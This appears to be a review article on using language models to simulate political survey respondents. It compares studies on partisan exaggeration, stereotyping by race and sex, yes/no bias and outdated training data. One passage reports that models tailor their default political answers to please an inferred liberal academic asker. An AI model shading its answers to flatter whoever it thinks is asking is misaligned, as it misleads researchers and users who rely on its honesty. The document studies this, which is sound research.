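Researchers also need some issues on which the liberal answer is "yes" and others on which it is "no", because a model may simply favour one of the words. People tend to agree with whatever a survey suggests, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that five models leaned towards "no" in English. When a neutral choice between two options was turned into a yes/no question, all five chose the second option, now "no", 31% to 203% more often. Four of them also gave more "no" answers when asked whether they *disagreed*, although "no" then meant the opposite. The study used legal texts and found no clear pattern in German or Polish, so the habit may not extend to political opinions.

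If it does, a model with no political leaning would look conservative on corporate statements, where the liberal answer is usually "yes", and liberal on a yes/no question about tariffs. Simple arithmetic can separate the two effects:

leaning towards the liberal side = (midpoint error where "yes" is liberal − midpoint error where "no" is liberal) ÷ 2

tendency to say "yes" = (sum of the two midpoint errors) ÷ 2

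If "approve" counts as "yes", the invented percentages for unions and tariffs give a leaning of (−9 − 9) ÷ 2 = −9 and a tendency to say "yes" of zero. This calculation assumes that the leaning and the tendency to say "yes" are each as strong on one issue as on the other. It also doesn't correct for the ceiling effect, which pushes both midpoints in the conservative direction.

Another check is to remove the party label from the personas. If the model stereotypes people by party, this should remove most of the error. The researcher can keep age, sex, race and the other traits, weight the personas to match all adults and compare their approval of unions with the national figure of 71%. Approval well above that would suggest a liberal leaning. The model might still infer a party from a trait such as race and exaggerate its effect, but these errors should partly cancel across the population.

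Default answers seem to be the most direct evidence of a leaning, but they are hard to interpret because many tests force a model to agree or disagree with a statement. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that such tests can't distinguish a liberal leaning from forced answers that happen to match liberal positions. When prompts were open-ended, the model it examined tended to list the views on each side. A study of default answers should therefore include some answers in the model's own words.

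A model may also adapt its answers to the person it infers is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) had models describe the likely asker of a plain survey question, and 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 highly partisan questions, the models identified the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted 75% of the time. A default answer could thus be partly tailored to please a supposedly liberal academic. Researchers can test this by varying what the prompt says about the asker.

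Ceiling effects appear here too. When Törnberg and Schimmel told the models that a progressive Democrat was asking, those whose default answers leaned furthest left moved least, as would be expected if they had little room to move further.

Comparing default answers across several models can show whether a default leaning carries over into roles, which a test of one model can't. If it does carry over, the models with the most liberal default answers should also have the most liberal midpoint errors. If there is no such pattern, the leaning probably disappears when a model takes on a persona, or is too weak to matter.

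### Measures of individual answers

If each persona copies a real respondent, researchers can also compare the answers person by person, which reveals errors that cancel out in a party's total.

*Accuracy* is the share of personas that give the same answer as the person they copy. In Gallup's poll, 52% of Republicans approve of unions. If a model copies 100 Republicans who answer in that proportion and gets 58 right, its accuracy is 58%, compared with 52% for guessing "approve" every time. Shor and colleagues point out that always guessing the majority answer would be 90% accurate on an issue where 90% of people agree.

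*Proportionate reduction in error* measures how much better the model does than this kind of guessing:

proportionate reduction in error = (E₁ − E₂) ÷ E₁

E₁ is the number of errors from always guessing the majority's answer, and E₂ is the number the model makes. For the Republicans above, the result is (48 − 42) ÷ 48, or 0.125. Suppose the model gets 85 of 100 Democrats right, while guessing the majority's answer gets 89 right. The result is then (11 − 15) ÷ 11, or −0.36. The model is much more accurate for Democrats than for Republicans, but for Democrats it is less accurate than guessing the majority's answer.

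Chen and colleagues used harder comparisons, including a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among real people with the same education, race, sex and political views. To keep the test fair, they built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half. If fewer than 20 people matched, the table used only education and race. A chatbot that predicts no better than this table adds nothing to what the survey already shows about people with those traits.

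No method will get everyone right, because people with the same traits disagree. One of the hardest cases that Ahnert and colleagues found in a 2016 election survey was a strong Democrat from California who reported voting for Trump.

*Variance explained*, written η² ("eta squared"), measures how much a trait matters. It is the variation between groups divided by the total variation, and runs from 0, when the trait has no relationship to the answers, to 1, when it determines them. For a yes/no question and two groups of equal size, it is:

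η² = (party gap ÷ 2)² ÷ [midpoint × (1 − midpoint)]

With the gap and midpoint expressed as fractions rather than percentages, η² for real voters on unions is 0.185² ÷ (0.705 × 0.295), or 0.16. For the invented personas, it is 0.56. The party gap is only about twice as large among the personas (73 points, compared with 37), but party explains more than three times as much of the variation because the formula squares the gap. Exaggeration therefore looks greater when a study reports η² than when it reports the party gap.

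Chen and colleagues subtract the human η² from the model's and call the result a *stereotyping index*. The invented personas score +0.40 on unions and +0.45 on tariffs.

To calculate η², researchers have to turn answers into numbers, which is awkward when the answers have no natural order. *Cramér's V* avoids this by comparing the number of people who give each answer with the number expected if the trait made no difference:

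V = √[χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1))]

χ² ("chi-squared") adds up (actual − expected)² ÷ expected for every combination of group and answer. The number of people is n, and k is the number of groups or the number of answers, whichever is smaller.

If 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans answered as in Gallup's poll on union influence, 73 Democrats and 19 Republicans would want unions to have more influence. If party made no difference, those 92 people would be split evenly, with 46 in each party. Comparing the actual and expected counts for all four answers ("more", "the same amount", "less" and "no opinion") gives a χ² of 68.4 and a V of √(68.4 ÷ 200), or 0.59. If every simulated Democrat wanted more influence and every simulated Republican wanted less, V would be 1.

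Both η² and V tend to be too high in small samples. With seven political categories and 100 personas, η² averages 6 ÷ 99, or about 0.06, even if political views have no effect. Chen and colleagues used about 100 personas per question but took the human figures from thousands of people, so small positive values of their index may be partly noise. Chance can't explain their largest differences, such as 67% against 1.5% for the effect of political views on confidence in banks.

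Personas should also give fairly stable answers. Approval of 52% could mean that 52 out of 100 personas always approve of unions, or that all 100 approve about half the time. Asking every persona twice distinguishes these cases. In a survey that Bang and colleagues used as a benchmark, real people moved to the other side of the scale in only 8.1% of cases when asked again ten days later.

### Polls newer than the training data

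A model without web search can't learn about changes in opinion after its cutoff, the date its training text ends. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested. Trump unveiled his tariff policy 16 months later, so this model's answers about it could only be guesses based on his first term and his campaign.

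A model can appear both to stereotype voters and to lean conservative just because it is out of date. If its personas reproduced the 2025 union approval figures that Axios reported, the gap between the parties would be 12 points wider than in Gallup's 2026 poll, and the midpoint would be 5 points lower.

Researchers can detect this by comparing the same simulated answers with polls from several years. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes a test that uses yearly surveys of computer security staff from 2017 to 2025. The test checks whether a model's answers fit surveys from before the model's cutoff better than later ones, or don't change with the year. Gallup's yearly union question would suit the same test. An error probably comes from old data if it is small before the cutoff and grows afterwards, but probably doesn't if it is equally large in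 every year. The test needs several years of polls because the Republican figure in any single poll is noisy.

Using only older polls creates the opposite problem, because a model may have seen the published results during training and reproduce them, which would make its simulated voters look more accurate than they are. Shor and colleagues chose a 2021 survey because that was the last year they were reasonably sure all their models' training data covered. To guard against reproduced results, Ahnert and colleagues included Germany's 2025 election, whose survey results were unlikely to be in their models' training data.

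Chatbots that can search the web may find a new poll and copy its figures, so researchers should turn search off or report that it was on. They should also record the date and the exact model version. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots' ratings of presidential actions for about a month. Most chatbots' ratings drifted only slightly further after the first day, but Mistral's average change grew from 0.67 points to about 1.0, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system.

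## How models exaggerate the difference between the parties

When chatbots play Democrats and Republicans, the two sides usually disagree more than real Democrats and Republicans do. In tests by Bang and colleagues, the simulated party gap was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. Researchers have rarely tested party personas on unions, corporate statements or tariffs, so nearly all the evidence comes from other issues, including taxes, abortion and trust in banks.

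### Tests on the three questions

The closest thing to a direct test is on tariffs. In 2026 experiments, Morris and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer 16 questions in the roles of 1,000 simulated adult citizens. In one question, they noted that the US had recently increased tariffs on a range of imports and asked whether people approved or disapproved "of these new tariffs".

The model gave a probability for each of five answers, from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove" plus "don't know". Across all the personas, these probabilities differed from the real figures, drawn from about 15,000 Verasight interviews, by an average of 5.3 points per answer. The five errors add up to 26.5 points, with overestimates and underestimates each making up half. Total approval could therefore be wrong by up to 13 points, or exactly right if the only errors were in how strongly people approved or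 disapproved.

Those figures are for all adults. Morris and colleagues give errors by party only as averages over the 16 questions (13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents), which don't show how far apart the simulated parties were on tariffs. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in simulated ones doing badly.

Shor and colleagues took their 30 questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey with over 17,000 respondents. Four of the questions are about trade and several are about public spending, but none is about wages. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to some of the 30 questions, with the lowest and highest results from the 100 orderings of the persona's facts described earlier.

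| Policy | Average simulated support | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tariff | 66% | 61–71% |
| Joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 52% | 44–58% |
| Tariffs on metals | 32% | 27–35% |
| Tariffs on China | 31% | 26–34% |
| Expanding Medicaid, public health insurance for poorer people | 70% | 66–76% |
| Cutting police spending | 45% | 36–52% |
| Raising police spending | 39% | 34–45% |

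Simulated support for a carbon tariff, which charges for the emissions from producing imported goods, was twice as high as for the other two tariffs. The model may have been following party labels, since Democrats favour climate policy and Trump introduced the other two. But real voters may well make the same distinction, and Shor and colleagues do not break down the answers to these questions by party.

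No published study appears to have asked party personas whether they approve of unions. The closest is *CommunityLM* (2022), which used language models of partisan communities instead of a chatbot playing individual voters. It had the models complete phrases such as "labor unions are the" and compared the results with a 2020 survey, in which 3,080 Americans rated how warmly they felt towards 30 people and groups, including labor unions and big business, from 0 to 100. Feeling warmly towards unions isn't the same as approving of them, but researchers could easily adapt the survey's question for personas.

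There appears to be no test at all on corporate statements.

### How far apart simulated parties are on other issues

Bang and colleagues compared personas simulated by three models with the real respondents to three surveys. One survey covered climate, financial regulation, infrastructure spending, veterans' care and taxes. Another, the 2024 General Social Survey, is a long-running academic survey that asked about subjects such as redistribution, guns and abortion. The third covered federal spending. In the table, each figure is the simulated value divided by the real one, so a perfect simulation would score about 1.

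| Model and survey | Party gap | Spread of opinion within parties | Variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, five policy areas | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3.8, General Social Survey | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen3.8, federal spending | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma 4, five policy areas | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma 4, General Social Survey | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma 4, federal spending | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
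| GPT-6.1-Sol, five policy areas | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

The simulated parties are too far apart, and the answers within each party are too similar. Both errors increase the share of variation in answers that party explains, which is why the last column has the largest numbers. A ratio of 7.56 is possible only because party explains so little of the variation among real people, at most about 13% in that survey (100 ÷ 7.56).

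The personas' opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that mainly the politically engaged are consistently liberal or conservative. Bang and colleagues write that the simulated public "behaves like a population of ideologues". Many real Republicans approve of unions but oppose corporate statements, and such a public would include few people like them.

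Some of the exaggeration may come from the age of the benchmarks. The survey on five policy areas comes from a study published in 2018 and the one on federal spending from a study published in 2017, and real partisans may have moved further apart since. Both open models came closest to the real party gap on the 2024 survey, though Qwen's gap was still 39% too wide and Gemma's 56% too wide. GPT-6.1-Sol's gap of 2.23 comes only from the 2018 study, so it could be somewhat overstated.

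These ratios can't apply to every question. The real party gap on Trump's tariffs is 64 points, and a gap can't exceed 100, so a model could exaggerate it by a factor of 1.56 at most. The real gaps on unions and corporate statements are 37 and 38 points, so a model could exaggerate those much more.

Shor and colleagues found a similar pattern across far more models. The abstract of their working draft mentions 18, but its tables list about 30. The first column below shows the share of individual answers a model got right. The next three show the median error, in percentage points, in the share of people supporting a policy. The last shows the extra distance between the parties on a single left–right scale, which a statistical model estimated from all 30 answers.

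| Model | Individual answers right | Error, everyone | Error, Democrats | Error, Republicans | Extra distance between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72% | 8 | 12 | 24 | +256% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 7 | 12 | 25 | +269% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71% | 7 | 12 | 30 | +271% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 10 | 11 | 19 | +94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 13 | 12 | 24 | +59% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 65% | 22 | 14 | 28 | +22% |

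The simulated parties were too far apart in 26 of the 27 models for which the draft gives this distance, so the direction of the error is clear. Distances on this kind of scale also grow when people answer consistently, so an extra 271% doesn't mean that the party gap on a typical question was nearly four times too wide.

Every model was also less accurate about Republicans than about Democrats. The errors for each party tend to be larger than the error for the whole sample, because errors in opposite directions cancel out when the groups are combined. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average error within the three party groups, weighted by their size, was about 21 points, while the error for the whole sample was 10.

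Trust in banks is perhaps the most striking case, because it has little to do with politics among real Americans. Chen and colleagues used a General Social Survey question on whether people have "a great deal", "only some" or "hardly any" confidence in the people running banks and financial institutions. The share of real Americans answering "a great deal" ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political groups, from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's answers and up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. On whether men should work while women look after the home, the figures were about 10% and 60–69%.

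Those percentages make the simulated disagreement sound wider than it may be. If every liberal persona answered "hardly any" and every conservative one "only some", political views would explain all of the variation, even though the two answers are next to each other on the scale. The banks question is also an extreme case. For the typical combination of question and trait in the American survey, the extra variation explained was between 3 and 10 percentage points. This measure covered three of the ten questions, since the others had answers with no natural order. A simpler measure, the widest difference between any two groups, covered more of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically made that difference 2.3 times too large.

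Shor and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo matched average opinion fairly well but overestimated polarisation. The model took on the personas of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies and rated groups such as liberals and conservatives from 0 to 100. As a Democrat, it rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and its ratings for partisans were often off by 10 to 20 points. The exaggeration came partly from the party label, but removing party and ideology from the personas made the ratings of political groups much less accurate.

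### Why better guesses can mean a wider gap

In Shor and colleagues' results, the models that were best at predicting individuals tended to put the parties furthest apart. This can happen because the best guess for each individual hides disagreement within a party. In Gallup's August 2026 poll, 73% of Democrats wanted unions to have more influence. A model given only someone's party does best by predicting "more" for every Democrat, which is right 73% of the time but makes the party look unanimous. If it instead predicted "more" for a random 73% of Democrats, the total would be correct, but only 61% of its individual predictions would be (0.73² + 0.27²).

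High accuracy on individuals is therefore no evidence that a model has the party gap right. The accuracy was also not very high. The scores in the draft imply that always guessing the majority answer would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 72% for the best model. Chen and colleagues' models did no better than their lookup table, which was right 59% of the time. A standard statistical model using the same traits reached 62%.

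The models seem to use party as their main shortcut. Shor and colleagues used regressions to estimate how strongly each trait predicted the real and the simulated answers, and found that the models relied heavily on party on every issue analysed.

### Rare groups and the order of the facts

GPT-3.5 Turbo poorly predicted the views of Black Republicans, although silicon samples might seem most useful for groups like this that ordinary polls hardly reach. Shor and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of the 121 Black Republicans in their survey. Its figures were off by 27 points on average, and it identified the majority position on only half the questions, no better than chance.

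The draft's figures only partly support its conclusion that models do much worse on rarer groups. The average error was slightly larger for the more than 4,000 White Republicans (29 points) than for Black Republicans, and it was smaller for Black Democrats (21 points). Party seems to have affected the error more than group size did. However, the model picked the majority side on 83% of questions for White Republicans and on fewer for Black Republicans, possibly because Black Republicans' real opinions were closer to an even split. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so its own figures for them have a margin of error of up to 9 points.

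The order of the facts in the persona is a separate source of error, and it affected some questions more than the one about tariffs on metals. Shor and colleagues tried 100 orderings, and the highest and lowest support differed by at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions. The largest difference was on a question about abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, where support ranged from 21% to 41%.

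These swings are the extremes of 100 runs. Most runs were much closer together, with a standard deviation between 1.3 and 4 points, depending on the question. Some of this variation may be ordinary randomness in the model's answers. It could still mislead a researcher comparing two similar policies or two models with similar scores. But the order of the facts is unlikely to explain errors of almost 30 points for Republicans.

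### Why the party label dominates

One likely reason is that text about the parties mostly describes politicians and activists, whose opinions are more consistent than those of voters. This fits the overly consistent opinions that Bang and colleagues found. The explanation is an inference, because none of these studies traced the models' answers back to their training text.

Even accurate text about ordinary voters might give a lopsided picture, since people tend to describe a group by what sets it apart. In Gallup's August 2026 poll, 49% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats wanted unions to have less influence. That answer distinguishes Republicans from Democrats, but about half of Republicans don't give it. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) applies this idea to language models. The heuristic in the title is the habit of judging a group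 by its most distinctive traits.

Another explanation is that the model picks the most likely answer instead of reflecting the spread of opinion in a group. Chen and colleagues favour a version of this, in which the model matches each profile to a stereotyped "typical" response. It would explain why opinions vary little within simulated parties and why accuracy is linked to exaggeration.

The tendency to pick each group's most common answer can't fully explain the exaggeration. The models also seem to have the groups' opinions wrong. For the two open models, Bang and colleagues drew answers at random according to the models' probabilities, which gave less likely answers a chance, and the party gap was still too wide. Qwen's personas were, if anything, too changeable, repeating their answers less often than real people do. The question on banks is further evidence. Real liberals and conservatives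 differ so little on it that their most common answers are probably the same, so a model that simply picked those answers would show little or no political divide.

A test on union approval could help to separate these explanations. If the personas stated only a party, a well-informed model that always picked the most likely answer would show no party gap, as an earlier section explained. If the model had instead learned about Republicans from their politicians, most Republican personas would disapprove of unions and the gap would be far too wide.

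Prompts may also encourage stereotyping. People rarely mention facts that don't matter, so a model may treat a party label as a hint that party should decide the answer. Some prompts go further, such as the one Morris and colleagues used in 2026, which told GPT-5.4 to consider the person's "party identification and ideology", and what positions these implied, before anything else.

### Simulated parties that were too close together

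Despite that instruction, the simulated parties in this experiment differed less than the real ones, so the experiment is the main evidence against a general tendency to exaggerate. The gap may have been too small because some personas had the wrong party or ideology. The questions and the prompt may also have contributed.

Many of the 16 questions were about Trump or policies closely tied to him, on which real partisans are often nearly unanimous. A model can hardly exaggerate the unity of a party that is already 95% on one side, and it will understate that unity if it gives each persona an 85% chance of taking that side. The prompt also recommended high rates of "don't know", such as 18–35% on obscure policies. If 15% of each party's answers changed to "don't know", a party gap of 64 points would shrink to 54.

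Asking for probabilities instead of single answers didn't reliably reduce exaggeration in Chen and colleagues' tests, though it may sometimes do so because minority views then count towards the total. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the American questions, the extra variation explained by a typical trait was 8 percentage points with single answers and 10 with probabilities.

Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, had GPT-5.2 play 2,000 real survey respondents and answer 52 questions, and again the results were too close to the middle. Each extra 10 points of support for an answer among real people added only about 8 points in the simulation. These are national totals, though, and stereotyping can also pull them towards the middle. If 90% of people in both parties support a policy but the model has half of the Republicans oppose it, the national figure moves towards 50%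 because the model exaggerates the party gap.

The model's average error in that study was 12 points on politics and 14.5 points overall. Some of its most accurate answers were on questions that divide the parties. For example, it was off by 3.4 points on whether capitalism is working for the average American, but by 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees. Relying on party evidently works well when party determines the answer, so approval of Trump's tariffs is much easier for a chatbot to estimate than approval of unions.

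### Do people make the same mistake?

A defender of silicon samples could reply that some people also overestimate how far apart the parties are. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered questions about the environment and estimated the other party's answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, Democrats averaged 4.15 and Republicans 3.73, a difference of 0.42. Democrats guessed 2.16 for Republicans, implying a difference of almost 2 points, nearly five times the real one. But Republicans guessed 3.96 for Democrats, slightly underestimating the difference.

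Models can exaggerate the difference between the parties more than people do. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* compares real party averages from the American National Election Studies with people's and models' predictions of them. The models tended to place Republicans further to one side and Democrats further to the other than both the real averages and people's guesses, though results varied somewhat between models and topics.

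People's misperceptions of the other party are a poor excuse for similar errors in a silicon sample, because the sample stands in for a poll, and pollsters ask Republicans themselves what they think. Misperceptions matter more as a possible cause of the errors, since people who misjudge the other party also write about it online. If Democrats' mistakes about Republicans are common in training text, that might help to explain why models do worst on Republicans. Reproducing these mistakes is useful only when a researcher wants to study them, as in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), which uses personas to approximate partisans' misperceptions of each other.

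### Do newer models do better?

Newer and larger models have not reliably reduced the exaggeration. In Shor and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the same median error for the whole public as the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 7 points, but its error was larger for Democrats (20 points, up from 12) and Republicans (33, up from 25). OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had a smaller error than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo for Republicans (19 points, down from 29) but a larger one for independents (21, up from 11).

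Using a larger model doesn't seem to reduce the exaggeration either. On the American survey, Chen and colleagues found more stereotyping in Claude Sonnet 4.6 than in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and more in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama than in the 8-billion-parameter one. Larger models probably reproduce the parties' positions more accurately, but that doesn't reduce stereotyping if the error comes from attributing those positions to voters.

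Giving the model more information about each person has had mixed results. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, added each person's voting record and actual opinion of Trump's tariffs to the personas, and used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o. A persona could therefore describe a Republican who disapproved of the tariffs, which should make it less stereotyped. The additions improved the match with individual people's answers. Of the four set-ups they compared, the one with GPT-5 and the tariff opinion was the most accurate on how people would vote in the midterm elections, but the least accurate on approval of Trump.

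Of the three models Bang and colleagues tested, GPT-6.1-Sol had the widest party gap. It is also the most recent model in any of these studies, tested in October 2026. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-6.1-Sol ran at a low reasoning setting and answered all 14 questions for a persona at once, so it could keep each answer consistent with the previous ones. A fairer test would give it one question at a time and use a recent survey.

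## What race, sex, age and income change in a persona's answers

A persona's race, sex, age or income can change a model's answer because the model infers party from the trait or links it directly to an opinion. On unions, party alone could account for most of the real difference between racial groups. In Gallup's August 2026 poll, 89% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 52% of Republicans approved of unions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that non-white Americans were 45% Democrats, 40% independents and 15% Republicans, and white Americans were 25%, 40% and 35%. Even if race made no difference within any party, 76% of non-white and 68% of white Americans would approve, close to Gallup's actual figures of 76% and 69%.

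When personas have no stated party, their answers on unions should therefore differ by about 7 points across racial groups. Most of that difference should disappear once the persona includes a party. A model can err by linking race to party too strongly, or by shifting the answer further for race when the party is already stated.

### An early test on ChatGPT

*Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier, 2023) compared answers from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, with those in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. Each persona had an ideology instead of a party, plus an age group, a sex and a label of white or non-white. The model wrote a short letter to a newspaper as each persona and gave the persona's position as a number. It answered each of seven questions 100 times for each of 80 types of person, and the resulting 56,000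 answers cost about $18.

The model did well on ideology. On five of the seven questions, its average answers for the five ideological groups correlated with the real ones at 0.86 or higher. But a correlation across five groups mostly shows that the model put them in the right order. On background checks for young gun buyers, the correlation was 0.91 even though the model split liberals and conservatives into two blocs and real support changed gradually from one group to the next.

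The model did much worse on age, race and sex, even though Sanders and colleagues had deliberately picked questions where these traits matter more than usual.

| Question | Real respondents | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe around police | Older people felt much safer | No such age difference |
| Feeling safe around police | Non-white people felt slightly less safe | About right |
| Producing more fossil fuels | Younger people were less favourable | No such age difference |
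| Importing prescription drugs | Women were more opposed | No such difference |
| Banning all abortions | Women and men differed little | A difference about half as large as that between ideologies |

The model both missed real differences and inflated small ones, possibly because people often write about abortion as a women's issue but rarely write about drug imports that way. If so, a model's demographic errors would depend on how people talk about an issue, and people strongly associate unions with manual workers.

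### Errors by race when the persona has a party

In Morris's 2025 test, the personas included both party and ideology. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, was off by about 4 points per answer on approval of Donald Trump, but its errors for some groups were much larger. 85% of its Black personas disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% of Black respondents in the survey. Among young people, the figures were 76% and 68%, and among people of "other" races, 40% and 60%. The average error across racial and age groups was 8 points.

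In the company's later, harsher summary of this test, Morris and colleagues mention errors of up to 30 points in small subgroups and about 15 points on average for Black and Hispanic respondents. The original report has an error of only 4 points for Hispanic respondents on Trump, so the 15-point average presumably includes other questions. The company sells human surveys, so such summaries are worth checking against the detailed results. If 12% of the 1,500 respondents were Black, the margin of sampling error for them would be about 7 points, too small to explain a 15-point error. For a group of 30 people, it would be about 18 points, so chance could account for much of a 30-point error.

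The model's failure to answer "don't know" distorted its results on zoning but hardly mattered here, because only 3% of real respondents gave that answer about Trump.

A model's error for Black respondents may come from party rather than race. Many Black respondents are Democrats, so a model that overstates how many Democrats disapprove of Trump will also overstate Black disapproval, even if race has no effect on its answers. Comparing Black and white personas within the same party would show whether race had its own effect, but Morris broke the results down only by race and by age. Shor and colleagues combined race and party, and the party label seemed to matter more in their results.

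The 2026 Verasight experiment with GPT-5.4 suggests the opposite. Average errors were about 7 or 8 points for groups defined by race, age or education and about 11 points for groups defined by party. Answers from the simulated party groups were too evenly split, but those from simulated Black voters, young people and graduates were not. Morris and colleagues call this paradoxical. The reason may be that each persona's race, age and education came from a real census record, but its party did not.

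That experiment was also an attempt to fix the missing "don't know" answers. Its prompt to GPT-5.4 stated that people who were younger, had less education or didn't follow the news were much more likely to have no opinion on policy. People with less education are generally more likely to have no opinion on unions, but if a researcher finds this pattern in the model's answers, the instruction alone may have produced it.

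### Personas with no party at all

If demographic traits predict opinion poorly, a persona built only from them shouldn't help much. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey. Two small open models answered each question without a persona and then in the role of each of about 2,350 respondents, described by sex, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity.

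| | Right without a persona | Right with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would have been right 27.3% of the time. Without a persona, a model can't tell respondents apart, so it can only give roughly the same answer for everyone. Adding eight facts about each person did not reliably make the answers more accurate.

Personas helped some groups slightly more than others, which the averages don't show. Without a persona, both models matched white respondents more often than Black ones, by 4.3 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen. With a persona, those gaps were 3.4 and 3.9 points. Accuracy for people on low incomes rose by nearly 2 points in both models. Most of these changes are too small to rule out chance. The larger changes tended to be in very small groups, such as the four farm owners for whom Qwen's accuracy rose by 6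 points, or about seven answers. Both models are also far weaker than current chatbots.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, used larger models and looked at the spread of answers as well as their accuracy. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Heidegger's term for the anonymous crowd.) They took two questions, on abortion and unauthorised immigrants, from the 2020 American National Election Studies and sorted the respondents into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion. They then had the models answer in the role of each group and recorded the probability they gave each answer.

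The table shows the share of groups in which more than 95% gave the same answer.

| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | Not given, but more varied |

The comparison probably makes the models look better than it should. The survey's 395 groups contain about 6,500 respondents, an average of 16 each, and a group with only one member is unanimous by definition. Real groups of a reasonable size must be more divided than the first row suggests.

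Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4's overall answers for a group depended on how much detail the persona included. In a real survey, women's views on abortion are the weighted average of the views of Protestant women, Catholic women, women with no religion and so on, but GPT-4's answers didn't add up this way. When the persona included only sex, race and education, the most common answer was that abortion should always be a woman's choice, which about half of real respondents chose. When Li and colleagues added religion and averaged the groups in their real proportions, the most common answer became that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, which about 23% of real respondents chose. The chance that a simulated woman's answer matched a real woman's fell from about 50% to 35%.

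A likely cause is that GPT-4 based its answer almost entirely on religion when a persona was "Protestant" or "Roman Catholic", labels that together describe more than half of the respondents. Totals on immigration were steadier, but largely because the models gave almost every group the same answer.

### Flattening and exaggeration

These results involve two errors, and a model can easily make both. *Flattening* makes the members of a group too similar to one another, while *exaggeration* makes groups too different from one another.

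The table compares Gallup's June 2022 figures on whether businesses should take public stances with invented figures from a simulation.

| | Women in favour | Men in favour | Difference | Chance that two women disagree | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 52% | 43% | 9 points | 50% | 48% |
| Simulated | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 32% | 50% |

The simulated women agree with one another too often, as do the simulated men, and the gap between the sexes is much too large. Neither error is visible in the national figure, which is almost perfect.

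This is partly a matter of arithmetic. For any question:

total variation = average variation within groups + variation between groups

On a yes/no question, the total variation in answers is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of everyone who answers "yes". With equal numbers of women and men, the real figures give a total of 0.249, with 0.247 within the groups and 0.002 between them. The simulated figures give a total of 0.25, with 0.16 within and 0.09 between. A silicon sample that gets the national share right also gets the total variation right, so if it understates the variation within groups, it must exaggerate the differences between them.

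Each group here is defined by all the traits in a persona combined, so the calculation doesn't show which trait accounts for the excess. When a persona includes a party, party is the obvious candidate. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, for example, opinion was too uniform within parties and too different between them. Li and colleagues' abortion test left party out, and religion may have taken its place.

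Flattening can also remove differences between groups, if the national figure is wrong. If a model gave each sex's most common answer on unions, the real 6-point difference between women and men would vanish, as would the party gap. On corporate statements in 2022, the same method would have put all women on one side and all men on the other. So we can't infer much from a model's exaggeration of sex differences on one question about what it will do on another.

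### Adding a life story

More detailed personas can make exaggeration worse. Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, gave four models a moral psychology questionnaire that asks people to rate their agreement with statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity on a six-point scale. The models answered first as a liberal or a conservative, and then as one with a life story, such as a conservative 61-year-old Protestant who owned a hardware store in a small town in Iowa. The table shows how much more (+) or less (−) the personas agreed with the statements than real liberals and conservatives did.

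| Statements about | Liberal, no story | Liberal with story | Conservative, no story | Conservative with story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.80 | +0.56 |
| Fairness | +0.09 | −0.07 | +0.63 | +0.29 |
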